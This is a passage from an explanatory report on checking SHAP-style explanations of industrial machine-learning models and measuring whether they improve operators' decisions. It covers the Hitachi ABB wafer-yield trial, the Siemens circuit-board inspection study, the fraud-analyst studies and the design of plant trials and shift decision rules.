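For the pump, the engineer might write that in a bearing fault, vibration should contribute most to the risk, temperature should also raise it, and oil pressure should hardly matter. The engineer should also write down which results would make the explanation fail the check, such as vibration lowering the risk or oil pressure appearing among the top three inputs.

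Kaur and colleagues' survey suggests mixing false explanations with the real ones as another precaution. Reviewers should know that some are false but not which ones, and the review should use old alarms so that nobody acts on a false explanation. The organiser can create a false explanation by swapping the names of two inputs or reversing the direction of one.

Suppose a team estimates from earlier tests that about 80% of its explanations are sound, or odds of 4 to 1. An engineer then reviews ten real explanations and ten false ones.

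| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real explanations approved | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False explanations approved | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| How much an approval multiplies the odds | 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 | 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 |
| Chance that an approved explanation is sound | 82% | 95% |

Both engineers approved nine out of ten genuine explanations, so only the false ones showed a difference between them. Engineer A's approval adds almost nothing to what the team already knew. Twenty explanations are too few to measure either engineer's judgment precisely, but enough to identify someone who approves nearly everything.

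The review form should ask about each important input separately. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts who reviewed explanations of suggested machine settings consistently skipped the detailed attributions and went straight to the recommendation. An expert who does this may approve the recommendation without considering the reasons for it. The same experts preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar" and percentages to raw units, so reviewers may also read more of the form if its figures are simpler.

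### Find out who or what is wrong

When an explanation conflicts with a written expectation, the team has to find out why. The likely causes call for different checks.

| Possible cause | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| The expert's expectation is wrong or incomplete | Write a corrected expectation and test it on records that nobody has used yet |
| The data are wrong | Look at the raw signals, the maintenance log and the way the plant fills in missing readings |
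| The explanation is wrong | Repeat the faithfulness tests on this case |
| The model has learned something unsound | Change the input in question and see whether the output moves the wrong way |

Expectations can be wrong, as in a DeepNetwork project on car loans for people with poor credit. A data scientist noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month, thought this must be an error, and wanted to correct the data. Two senior colleagues told him to leave it alone, because people with good salaries can still have debts or a past bankruptcy. They were probably right, but checking a few dozen applications would have been better evidence that the incomes were real than the colleagues' seniority was.

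*Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) describes an industrial case in which an expert named one electric current reading as the key sign of a worn bearing. When a failure began, the typical SHAP value for that reading fell below zero, contrary to the expert's knowledge. The proposed procedure treats such a change as an alert. A specialist then looks at the raw signals and recent repairs to decide whether the machine is failing or has only started making a different product. This is a sensible use of a mismatch, because the specialist learns which signal to examine but still makes the diagnosis.

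An expert can also approve a correct explanation of a model that breaks a physical rule. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examines models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. One prediction broke a rule about groundwater depth, but SHAP ranked groundwater depth last of the inputs, with a contribution of only −0.12. An engineer reading the SHAP chart from the top would probably have worried about other inputs. SHAP correctly divided the prediction among the inputs, but it does not check whether a prediction obeys physics.

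A chart covering many cases did reveal a different fault in the same model. As ground shaking increased, its contribution dropped sharply over part of the range when it should have kept rising. Written expectations should therefore include rules that apply across the whole range, such as "more vibration never lowers the risk". The model builder can test this rule by raising the vibration reading in many records and checking whether the predicted risk ever falls.

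### An attribution is not a cause

Even if an engineer agrees with the model's prediction and with an explanation that attributes it to vibration, reducing the vibration might not save the pump. If a worn bearing causes both the vibration and the failure, fitting a damper to the casing would lower the vibration reading and the predicted risk, but the bearing would keep wearing out. If the vibration itself is loosening the bolts, the damper would help. The model could make the same prediction, with the same SHAP values, in both cases.

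*Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes this gap using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's levels of causal reasoning. A classifier works at the lowest level, learning which readings tend to occur with which outcomes. The highest level concerns what would have happened if something had been different, and the paper argues that methods such as SHAP implicitly treat the model as if it worked at that level. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same caution to evidence of computer attacks. SHAP values can support an investigator's conclusion, but they can't prove on their own that a suspect meant harm.

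The faithfulness tests don't close this gap, because they change one of the model's inputs, not the pump itself. To learn about the pump, somebody has to change it, keep everything else the same, and see what happens.

### Choosing what to change in a chip factory

Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, took this further step at a Hitachi ABB factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland. The factory makes transistor chips on thin silicon slices called wafers, which pass through 200 processes. Staff can measure the yield, the share of chips that work, only at the end, so any of the processes might have caused a low yield.

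The company supplied records of 1,197 production batches, each with 3,614 measured parameters. To keep its yields secret, it rescaled them so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. The average score was 82.1, with a standard deviation of 12.3. The researchers trained a model made of many decision trees on 957 batches and tested it on the other 240. Its average error was 6.2 points, compared with 9.1 for always guessing the average, so the model captured a real pattern but left much of the variation unexplained.

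Engineers can't investigate 3,614 parameters, so the researchers combined the SHAP values by process. The importance of process $k$ is

$$\Theta_k=\sum_{j\in P_k}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

where $P_k$ is the set of parameters measured in that process, $M$ is the number of batches, and $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the SHAP value of parameter $j$ for batch $i$. In words, they ignored the signs, averaged each parameter's contribution over all the batches, and added up the averages within each process.

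Process 25, an ion implantation process, had the highest importance at 4.18 points, followed by process 166, an etching process, at 2.30. Importance was below 0.1 for 159 of the 200 processes. It is only a guide to where to look. If two measurements from one process always contributed +3 and −3 points, they would cancel out in every prediction, but the process would still get an importance of 6.

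The next step was to find something people could change, because the important parameters were measurements that the engineers could not adjust directly. The engineers suggested that these measurements might depend on which machine had done the work. For each machine, the researchers therefore averaged the process's total contribution across the batches it had handled, this time keeping the signs.

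| Process | Average contribution by machine, in points of normalised yield | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Implantation (25) | QI613: −13.40; QI614: −11.42; QI615: +2.40 | QI615 |
| Etching (166) | QP211: −0.86; QP212: +1.57; QP232: −12.54; QP233: −13.48 | QP212 |

Simpler methods would have missed the etching process's role. Only one of the 3,614 parameters correlated with yield more strongly than 0.25, and it belonged to the implantation process. A linear model that keeps only the most useful inputs kept only that parameter.

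The researchers also repeated the analysis with a random forest, another type of model built from decision trees. The two models' rankings of the processes had a correlation of 0.93. Both models also ranked the same two processes highest and chose the same two machines, which is more reassuring than the correlation because the list is so long. Any bias in how the factory had assigned batches to machines would still affect both models.

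### Four groups of six wafers

To test the choices, Hitachi ABB made a new batch of 24 wafers and split it into four groups of six, or 372 chips per group. Two groups went through the chosen implantation machine and two through the machine with the worst score. The company divided the etching in the same way, so that each group had a different combination. All the wafers went through identical machines for every other process. Engineers call this a 2 × 2 factorial trial, and it produced these normalised yields:

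| | Worst etching machine (QP233) | Chosen etching machine (QP212) | Gain from changing etching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst implantation machine (QI613) | 38.2 | 85.7 | 47.5 |
| Chosen implantation machine (QI615) | 50.6 | 86.0 | 35.4 |
| Gain from changing implantation | 12.4 | 0.3 | Both changes: 47.8 |

Both choices went in the right direction. This is much better evidence than the historical records, because the other 198 processes can't explain the differences between the groups.

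One change alone gained 12.4 points and the other 47.5, but together they gained only 47.8, less than the sum of 59.9. Senoner and colleagues attribute this to the impossibility of restoring a damaged chip. The factory's experts thought that the poor implantation machines shed particles that make chips fail, and that the loading mechanism in the poor etching machines scratched the wafer in four places.

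Permanent damage alone doesn't fit the figures, though. If particles and scratches each ruined chips independently, a chip with both kinds of damage would survive only if both machines were changed. Changing both should then have gained at least as much as the two separate changes added together, but it gained less. The figures fit better if some chips failed only after passing through both poor machines, because changing either machine would have prevented those failures. If so, the poor etching machine accounted for a loss of about 35 points whichever implantation machine came first, and the combination of two poor machines for another 12. Chance differences between groups of six wafers could also have produced part of the pattern.

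As in the pump example, SHAP values would not predict the effect of a single change. SHAP would divide the 47.8 points into 6.35 for implantation and 41.45 for etching. A manager who had already changed the etching machine might expect about 6 more points from changing the implantation machine, but that change added 0.3 in the trial.

### Why the second-ranked process mattered more

The implantation process had nearly twice the importance score of the etching process, but the change to etching had by far the larger effect. Senoner and colleagues explain that the score covers all past batches, so it also depends on how often the factory used each machine. The poor implantation machines had handled relatively more batches than the poor etching machines.

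Suppose one bad machine lowers yield by 12 points per batch and handles 20% of batches, while another lowers it by 40 points and handles 4%. Averaged over all production, the first lowers yield by 2.4 points and the second by 1.6. The first should rank higher if the ranking is meant to show where the factory loses the most chips, but moving a single batch off the second machine saves far more.

This explains the ranking well, but not the size of the effects. Each machine's score is already an average over only the batches that used it. By those scores, moving from the worst implantation machine to the chosen one should have gained 15.8 points (2.40 + 13.40), and the etching change should have gained about 15.1 (1.57 + 13.48). The gains in the trial were 12.4 and 47.5. The model may have underestimated a rare but serious fault, or this batch may have been unusual. The attributions were useful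 for choosing which machines to test, but they predicted the results poorly.

### Two ways to report the gain

The 47.8-point gain is the difference between the best and worst combinations of machines. The factory did not normally send everything through the worst machines, so it could not expect its average yield to rise by nearly that much.

Hitachi ABB also compared the group that received both changes with its historical average. Yield loss, the share of chips scrapped, was 21.7% lower in that group. If a factory scrapped 10% of its chips, the same reduction would lower that to about 7.8%. On the normalised scale, the difference was only 3.9 points, from 82.1 to 86.0.

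The 21.7% is closer to what a manager wants to know, but the evidence for it is weaker. It comes from comparing six wafers with years of other batches, which went through other processes under other conditions. About half of the historical batches scored above 85.5, so the treated wafers did about as well as a typical batch. This would be expected if most batches already used good machines and the benefit came from helping the minority that would otherwise have used worse ones. But six wafers with a typical yield can't establish how much the factory's average would improve.

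### One batch, and a later rollout

The trial's main weakness is that it used one batch. A machine set up badly that day would look the same as one that always damages chips. Senoner and colleagues also give no margin of error for the four yields. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 38.2 and 85.7, but it could easily explain the 0.3-point difference between 85.7 and 86.0.

Repeating the trial on more batches would help, and the number depends on the size of the effect. To compare two groups of whole batches, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, a factory needs roughly

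$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

batches in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between batches and $\Delta$ is the improvement. With a standard deviation of 12.3, an improvement of 3.9 points would take about 156 batches per group, whereas a few batches would be enough for one of 47.8. Splitting each batch between machines, as Hitachi ABB did, should reduce the number, because wafers from one batch share most of their history.

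The researchers acknowledge that their method chooses actions based on correlations, and say that only an experiment can determine whether an action works. The method also can't identify a cause that never varied. Their example is an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature. The data contain no batch made at the right temperature for comparison, so the method assigns no importance to temperature. For the same reason, a pump model could not reveal that every pump in the plant has the wrong lubricant.

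After the trial, Hitachi ABB applied the method to a different chip, and the analysis pointed to two etching processes. Engineers made one change to each, and yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than it had been from February to June. The improvement lasted through both months, and the statistical test indicates that chance variation between chips is unlikely to explain it.

But the company had no control group, so other changes that summer could have contributed. It had also picked this chip because its yield was unusually low, and an unusually low yield often improves somewhat without any intervention, because part of it was bad luck. The 51.3% is therefore weaker evidence of cause than the 24 wafers, even though it comes from far more chips. The factory could have kept some batches on the old arrangement for a few weeks, although it would probably have lost chips in each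 of those batches.

Other reports of this kind have the same problem. Arya and colleagues describe a chip maker whose engineers wanted a decision tree they could read. The tree's most important inputs included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. Arya and colleagues mention no comparison group, and a change that small could have many causes.

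Hitachi ABB confirmed that its standard quality tools, which relied on correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had not detected either of the two etching processes. A linear model with added terms for curves and combinations had found nothing either. If the company had accepted only explanations that its engineers expected, it would have rejected both findings. When a surprising explanation has passed the reproducibility and faithfulness tests and nobody can find an error in the data, a small, safe trial is better than rejecting it.

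## Measuring whether explanations improve decisions

The trial at Hitachi ABB tested machines that engineers had chosen with the help of explanations. Most operators, such as circuit-board inspectors and fraud analysts, instead use explanations while deciding hundreds of cases, each in seconds or minutes. The company needs to know whether those decisions are better with the explanation than without it, and it can't tell this from operators' opinions, such as the trust ratings from BMW's goodwill assessors.

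### Four ways of deciding the same cases

A complete trial compares the results when different people, or the model itself, decide the same cases.

| Who decides | What the result is for |
|---|---|
| People alone | Shows how good decisions are without the model |
| People who see the model's output | Shows what the output adds to people's own judgment |
| People who see the output and an explanation | Shows what the explanation adds to the output |
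| The model alone | Shows whether people improve on the model or make it worse |

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews that shows why the last row is necessary. People alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly, people who saw the model's predictions judged 69% correctly, and the model alone judged 73% correctly. A company with only the first two figures would not know that the model did better alone. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, the model again scored 73%, people alone scored 81%, and people with the model scored 90%.

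Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with a model did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the model. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the model at the task. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the model. A plant may still need a person to decide for legal or safety reasons, but it should know how much accuracy it gives up.

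The trial also needs a better measure than plain accuracy, the share of correct decisions. If 28 of 200 circuit boards are defective, an inspector who approves every board is right 86% of the time. Balanced accuracy gives good and defective boards equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{good boards approved}}{\text{all good boards}}+\frac{\text{defective boards rejected}}{\text{all defective boards}}\right)$$

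The inspector who approves everything scores 50%, the same as someone tossing a coin.

Evaluators can also count how often people follow the model when it is wrong (overreliance) and how often they reject its output when it is right (wrongful overruling). An explanation can reduce one and increase the other.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested heatmaps at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Three of the five authors had also run the Hitachi ABB trial. All 56 available workers from one shift took part, but the researchers excluded six who did not finish in time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 averaged 13.8 years' experience.

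Each worker judged the same 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing or wrong component. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per picture. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often. Workers assigned at random to the second group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect.

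| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | – |

The gain of 7.7 points in balanced accuracy has a standard error of 2.2, so the true effect at this factory is probably between 3 and 12 points. The heatmaps did not significantly affect speed. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model alone. Of the workers who saw heatmaps, 73.1% beat the model.

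The percentages are based on very unequal numbers of correct and wrong predictions. Judging by its scores, the model missed two of the 28 defective boards and rejected three of the 172 good ones, so each worker saw 195 correct predictions and only five wrong ones. The average worker wrongly overruled about 13 correct predictions without heatmaps and about three with them, which accounts for nearly all the improvement. Workers also overruled more of the wrong predictions with heatmaps, 96.9% compared with 86.4%. That increase is statistically significant, but it amounts to about half a board per worker and is based on the same five pictures.

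### Checking the model or finding the defect

Senoner and colleagues argue that heatmaps let workers compare the model's prediction with their own knowledge. The heatmaps may also have helped simply by showing workers where to look. A worker who sees only a score of 40 knows that the board probably has a defect, but has only seconds to find it and may approve the board if nothing looks wrong. A heatmap points the worker to the defect, such as a missing component.

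The evidence fits this simpler account better. The anomaly heatmaps marked where a board differed from a faultless one, and the location of a suspected defect is new information to a worker. The researchers say that the heatmaps contained no more information "from an AI perspective" only because the score was the same for both groups. They repeated the task with non-experts recruited online, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points with heatmaps. If the benefit had depended mainly on knowledge of circuit boards, the non-experts should have gained much less than the factory workers did.

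The distinction affects where else the result is likely to hold, though it may not matter to a factory that only wants fewer mistakes. A pointer helps people search a crowded picture, but an operator looking at a SHAP chart of five pump readings has little to search for. A pointer can also lead people to the wrong place. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* describes two simulated chocolate-factory experiments in which highlights made inspection faster, but their effect on errors depended heavily on how accurate the model and the highlights were.

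A third group at Siemens could have helped separate the two accounts. Those workers would have seen the score and a marker from software that played no part in calculating it. If they had done as well as the heatmap group, knowing the location would have been enough. The researchers could also have told some workers that 195 of the model's 200 predictions were right, which might have led those workers to overrule fewer of them. No group worked without the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score alone helped or hurt.

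### Radiologists gained less and relied more on wrong predictions

The same paper describes a 2024 experiment in which 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, compared with 82.2% for the model alone. Radiologists with and without heatmaps found the same share of the X-rays with lesions, 90.4%, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms.

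Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the model's correct predictions than those without (82.1% against 72.4%), as the Siemens workers had. But they overruled fewer of its wrong predictions (50.8% against 57.7%). The model was wrong on five X-rays, so the difference is about a third of an X-ray per radiologist and could be chance. Even so, the experiment does not support the idea that heatmaps help experts catch a model's mistakes. One possible reason is that a missing component is obvious once a worker looks at the right spot, while a shadow on an X-ray can stay ambiguous, and highlighting it may make it look more suspicious.

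With heatmaps, these radiologists missed an average of 0.7 X-rays with lesions and raised about ten false alarms, while the model missed two and raised three. The radiologists had slightly higher balanced accuracy, but the model had higher plain accuracy, at 90% compared with about 79%. To choose between them, a hospital would first need to decide how many unnecessary scans it would accept to avoid missing one lesion.

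### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Fraud researchers have estimated the monetary value of this kind of choice. An online retailer's model approves low-risk payments automatically, declines high-risk ones, and leaves most of those in between to analysts. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested three professional analysts on this work in *How can I choose an explainer?* Many of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which develops fraud-detection systems.

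The analysts first saw only the data about each payment, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. Each explanation listed the six inputs with the largest attributions according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study with the same three analysts, using payments the analysts had not seen before. They changed the parts of the design that differed from the analysts' real work.

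| | 2021 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50%, set by the researchers | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measures | Accuracy, frauds caught, false alarms and time | Revenue lost and time |
| Payments reviewed | 200 each for data and score, 300 for each explanation method | 500 for each version |
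| Fake explanations | None | Random inputs, or irrelevant ones such as the seconds on the time stamp |

The results were as follows:

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Revenue lost, 2024 | Time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
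| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

In the 2021 study, analysts were most accurate but slowest when they saw only the data. Adding the model's score made them faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In the 2024 study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce lost revenue. Adding explanations brought no measurable improvement, and analysts took about 16 seconds longer with SHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. Fake explanations led to similar losses.

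Amarasinghe and colleagues call this a drastically different conclusion and describe the 2021 study as finding a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations. That overstates the contrast, because Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Their fall from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant only by their lenient 10% threshold. Neither study shows that explanations improve accuracy beyond the score alone, but their results differ on whether the score makes analysts more accurate.

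### Why the redesign changed the picture

The share of payments that are fraudulent affects which version looks best. In 2024, analysts with SHAP caught 38.4% of frauds and wrongly declined 10.6% of legitimate payments, while analysts with data alone caught 48.6% and wrongly declined 18.7%. At those rates, accuracy is about 82% with SHAP and 76% with data alone when 15% of payments are fraudulent. If half were fraudulent, data alone would be slightly ahead, by 65% to 64%. This may partly explain why data alone did so well in 2021. It doesn't explain the score's poor result that year, because at the 2024 rates the score would beat data alone with either share of fraud. That result may have been due to chance, since there were only 200 payments for each version.

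The new measure also changed the conclusion. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the cost of each kind of mistake from data and conversations with the analysts. A customer whose payment the retailer wrongly declines has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, and a returning customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one. Declining a legitimate payment therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. Approving a fraud costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. The measure, called percent dollar regret, is then

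$$\text{share of revenue lost}=\frac{0.8D+3F}{4L}$$

where $D$ is the value of legitimate payments declined, $F$ is the value of frauds approved, and $L$ is the value of all legitimate payments. The 4 counts each legitimate purchase once, plus three times its value for future purchases.

Suppose two analysts each review five payments of $100, one of them fraudulent. The first approves all five and loses $300 of a possible $1,600, or about 19%. The second declines the fraud and one legitimate payment, and loses $80, or 5%. Both have an accuracy of 80%, because accuracy counts every error equally. In the 2024 study, the score raised analysts' accuracy by leading them to decline fewer legitimate payments, but they caught hardly any more frauds, and a missed fraud costs the retailer much more than a declined legitimate payment.

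The researchers also added an assumed ten minutes to the time figures for every payment passed to a senior analyst. Analysts passed on 5.9% of payments with data alone and 2.2% with the score, and that difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Practice may have helped too, because the analysts saw data alone first, then the score, then the explanations. Among the explanations, they saw SHAP first and the fake ones last, so they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations before seeing the fake ones.

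The 2024 study is good evidence against a large benefit from these explanations, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and about 39% with each explanation method. Each version included only about 75 frauds, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

Analysts still felt better informed with explanations. They were "sure" of their decision over ten percentage points more often than with the score alone. In interviews, they asked for explanations that show how the highlighted inputs relate to past decisions, and for a screen that directs them to the relevant data. Such a screen would do something similar to what the heatmaps probably did at Siemens.

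### The average effect is small

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined results from 33 studies of classification tasks. Adding explanations to a model's output improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) in a comparison covering 7,706 people. People with both the output and an explanation did better than people with neither by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit came from the output.

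Haag's average of 0.09 may itself be too high, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The effects of attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly. The Siemens effect was roughly one standard deviation, more than ten times the average. The tasks and explanations varied widely, so Haag's average doesn't refute the Siemens result, but a company introducing explanations for a new task should start by expecting a small effect.

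Whether people learn the correct answers afterwards might explain some of the variation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. When people had explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, they and the model together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the true difference could be zero. A plausible reason is that people who never learn the right answer have little chance to discover which explanations to trust. But only ten of the papers included feedback, and none compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The fraud analysts did say that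 the lack of regular feedback was an important difference from their normal work.

### Following more advice is different from judging it better

An explanation can make an operator's decisions more accurate without helping the operator recognise the model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, and an operator follows 70% of its answers, chosen at random. The operator is right 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of the time. If attractive explanations persuade the operator to follow 90% of the answers, still chosen at random, accuracy rises to 70%, even though the operator follows 90% of the wrong answers instead of 70%.

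In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern with 240 people who judged used-car prices. The model combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications. The researchers chose cases so that the model's advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. When people could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and this improved their accuracy.

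Some people resist bad advice because they resist advice in general. In an art task described in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% in that task, and from 51% to 44% among dermatology professionals in a separate task. A trial should therefore include wrong predictions and report separately how often people follow wrong predictions and how often they overrule correct ones, because a single accuracy figure could hide a change in either.

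Other recent results are mixed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on visual puzzles. The model's prediction produced most of the gain, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of extra support, which included written and visual explanations. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, some domain experts received an explanation of the model's general logic at the start. They became better judges of their own ability and handed tasks to the model more often and more effectively. Using explanations this way, rather than to check one output at a time, may suit operators who can let the model handle routine cases.

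### A trial that a plant could run

A plant should test explanations with its own operators, under their normal working conditions and time limits. Some would work without the model, some with its output, and some with its output and the explanation, while the builder runs the model alone on the same cases. A fourth group could receive fake explanations, as in the 2024 fraud study, to show whether the content of the explanations affects decisions. Old cases with known outcomes are the safest to use, as in the expert review.

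The plant could add another comparison without taking more of the operators' time. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and others found that combining independent human and model judgments was more accurate than giving people the model's advice. The plant already has judgments from operators working without the model and from the model alone, so software can combine them afterwards.

The share of faults in a test should match normal work. In the Siemens test, 14% of the boards were defective, more than inspectors would usually see. Both groups saw the same boards, so the comparison between them is fair, but the benefit could differ on the production line. If only 10 boards in 1,000 were defective and the workers' error rates stayed the same, heatmaps would reduce missed defects from about 1.8 to 0.7 and wrongly rejected good boards from about 48 to 4. Most of the benefit would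 come from rejecting fewer good boards. The error rates might also change, because people may search less carefully when defects are rare.

A realistic set of cases contains few wrong predictions, so overreliance is hard to measure. A plant can run a separate session with many known model errors and then weight the results by how often the model is wrong in practice. If operators follow 20% of wrong predictions and overrule 5% of correct ones, and the model is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases, they will make about 20 × 0.2 + 980 × 0.05 = 53 mistakes per 1,000. Keeping the session separate matters because operators who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

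Before the trial, managers should agree on the cost of a missed fault, a false alarm and a minute of an operator's time. They should repeat the calculation with higher and lower costs, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did, to see whether the conclusion depends on their estimates.

The plant also needs enough people, because more cases can't make up for having too few. If $n$ operators each judge $m$ cases, the standard error of their average accuracy is about

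$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{nm}}$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of skill between people and $\sigma_c$ is the variation from case to case. Suppose these are 6 and 30 percentage points. Three people judging 500 cases each give a standard error of 3.5 points, while 30 people judging 50 cases each give 1.3. Both trials use 1,500 decisions.

A trial that compares separate groups needs roughly 15 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one at Siemens, assuming the same spread between workers, about 7.5 points. It needs about 98 per group to detect a gain of 3 points, and nearly 2,000 to detect Haag's average effect. Few plants have that many inspectors, so managers should decide beforehand how large an improvement would justify the cost of the explanations.

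A smaller plant can have each operator work both with and without explanations, on different cases, so that differences in skill matter less. Half should start with explanations and half without, so that practice doesn't favour one version. This design still requires more than three people, since explanations may help some operators and slow others down. Everyone should also practise with feedback before the trial, or the trial will measure their reactions to an unfamiliar screen.

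## Deciding whether to act, wait or refer the case

A trial shows whether explanations help operators on average, but an operator on a night shift has to decide whether to stop one pump with a high predicted risk, keep it running or call somebody. The operator has no time to rerun an explanation with 25 seeds or alter the inputs of a hundred old alarms. The plant therefore has to do most of the checking before release and leave the operator a few checks that take seconds or minutes.

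### Checks before release and checks during a shift

Before release, the builder, an independent tester and a process engineer should finish the repeated runs, the faithfulness tests and the comparison with written expectations. The operator benefits only if the dashboard shows the results. If vibration and temperature often swap places in the ranking between runs, the dashboard can show "order uncertain" beside them. If explanations passed the tests for bearing faults but failed for seal faults, it can leave the attributions out of seal alarms. It can also mark any pump running at a speed the tests didn't cover.

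The operator's own checks can then be short.

| Time | What the operator checks | If something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Whether the dashboard shows a warning about this case | Ignore the explanation and refer the alarm |
| Seconds | Whether the leading reading is up to date and agrees with a second sensor | Ignore the prediction and judge the pump by its other readings |
| Minutes | Whether a repair, a new product or a change of speed could account for the reading | Call the process engineer |
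| Minutes | Whether the pump itself is hot, noisy or leaking, as the explanation suggests | Call the process engineer |

A pump may still be faulty even if the explanation for its predicted risk fails a check. If a broken temperature sensor produced most of the 30% risk, the operator can't rely on the prediction and still doesn't know what condition the bearing is in.

A workable rule for the shift has four parts:

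- Stop the pump if a reading has passed a safety limit or somebody could get hurt, whatever the model's output or the explanation.
- Act on the prediction if the risk is above an upper limit and the quick checks find nothing wrong.
- Wait if the risk is below a lower limit and the quick checks find nothing wrong, and set a time to look again.
- Refer every other case to someone who can examine it properly.

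The plant also has to decide who has the authority to make each decision. Any operator should be able to stop the pump without asking permission, because an unnecessary stop usually costs far less than a failure. Keeping the pump running when the risk is above the upper limit should require the shift supervisor's agreement. The process engineer decides referred cases. The model builder can withdraw a faulty model but should not decide what happens to a pump.

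A referral needs a deadline and a default action. For example, if the engineer doesn't answer within 20 minutes, the operator should choose stopping or running, whichever costs less on average.

In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists better evidence of oversight than an organisation chart: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for intervening, the route for referring a case, and a record of what happened. Companies often assume that the chart is proof, according to the IAPP.

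### What a check is worth

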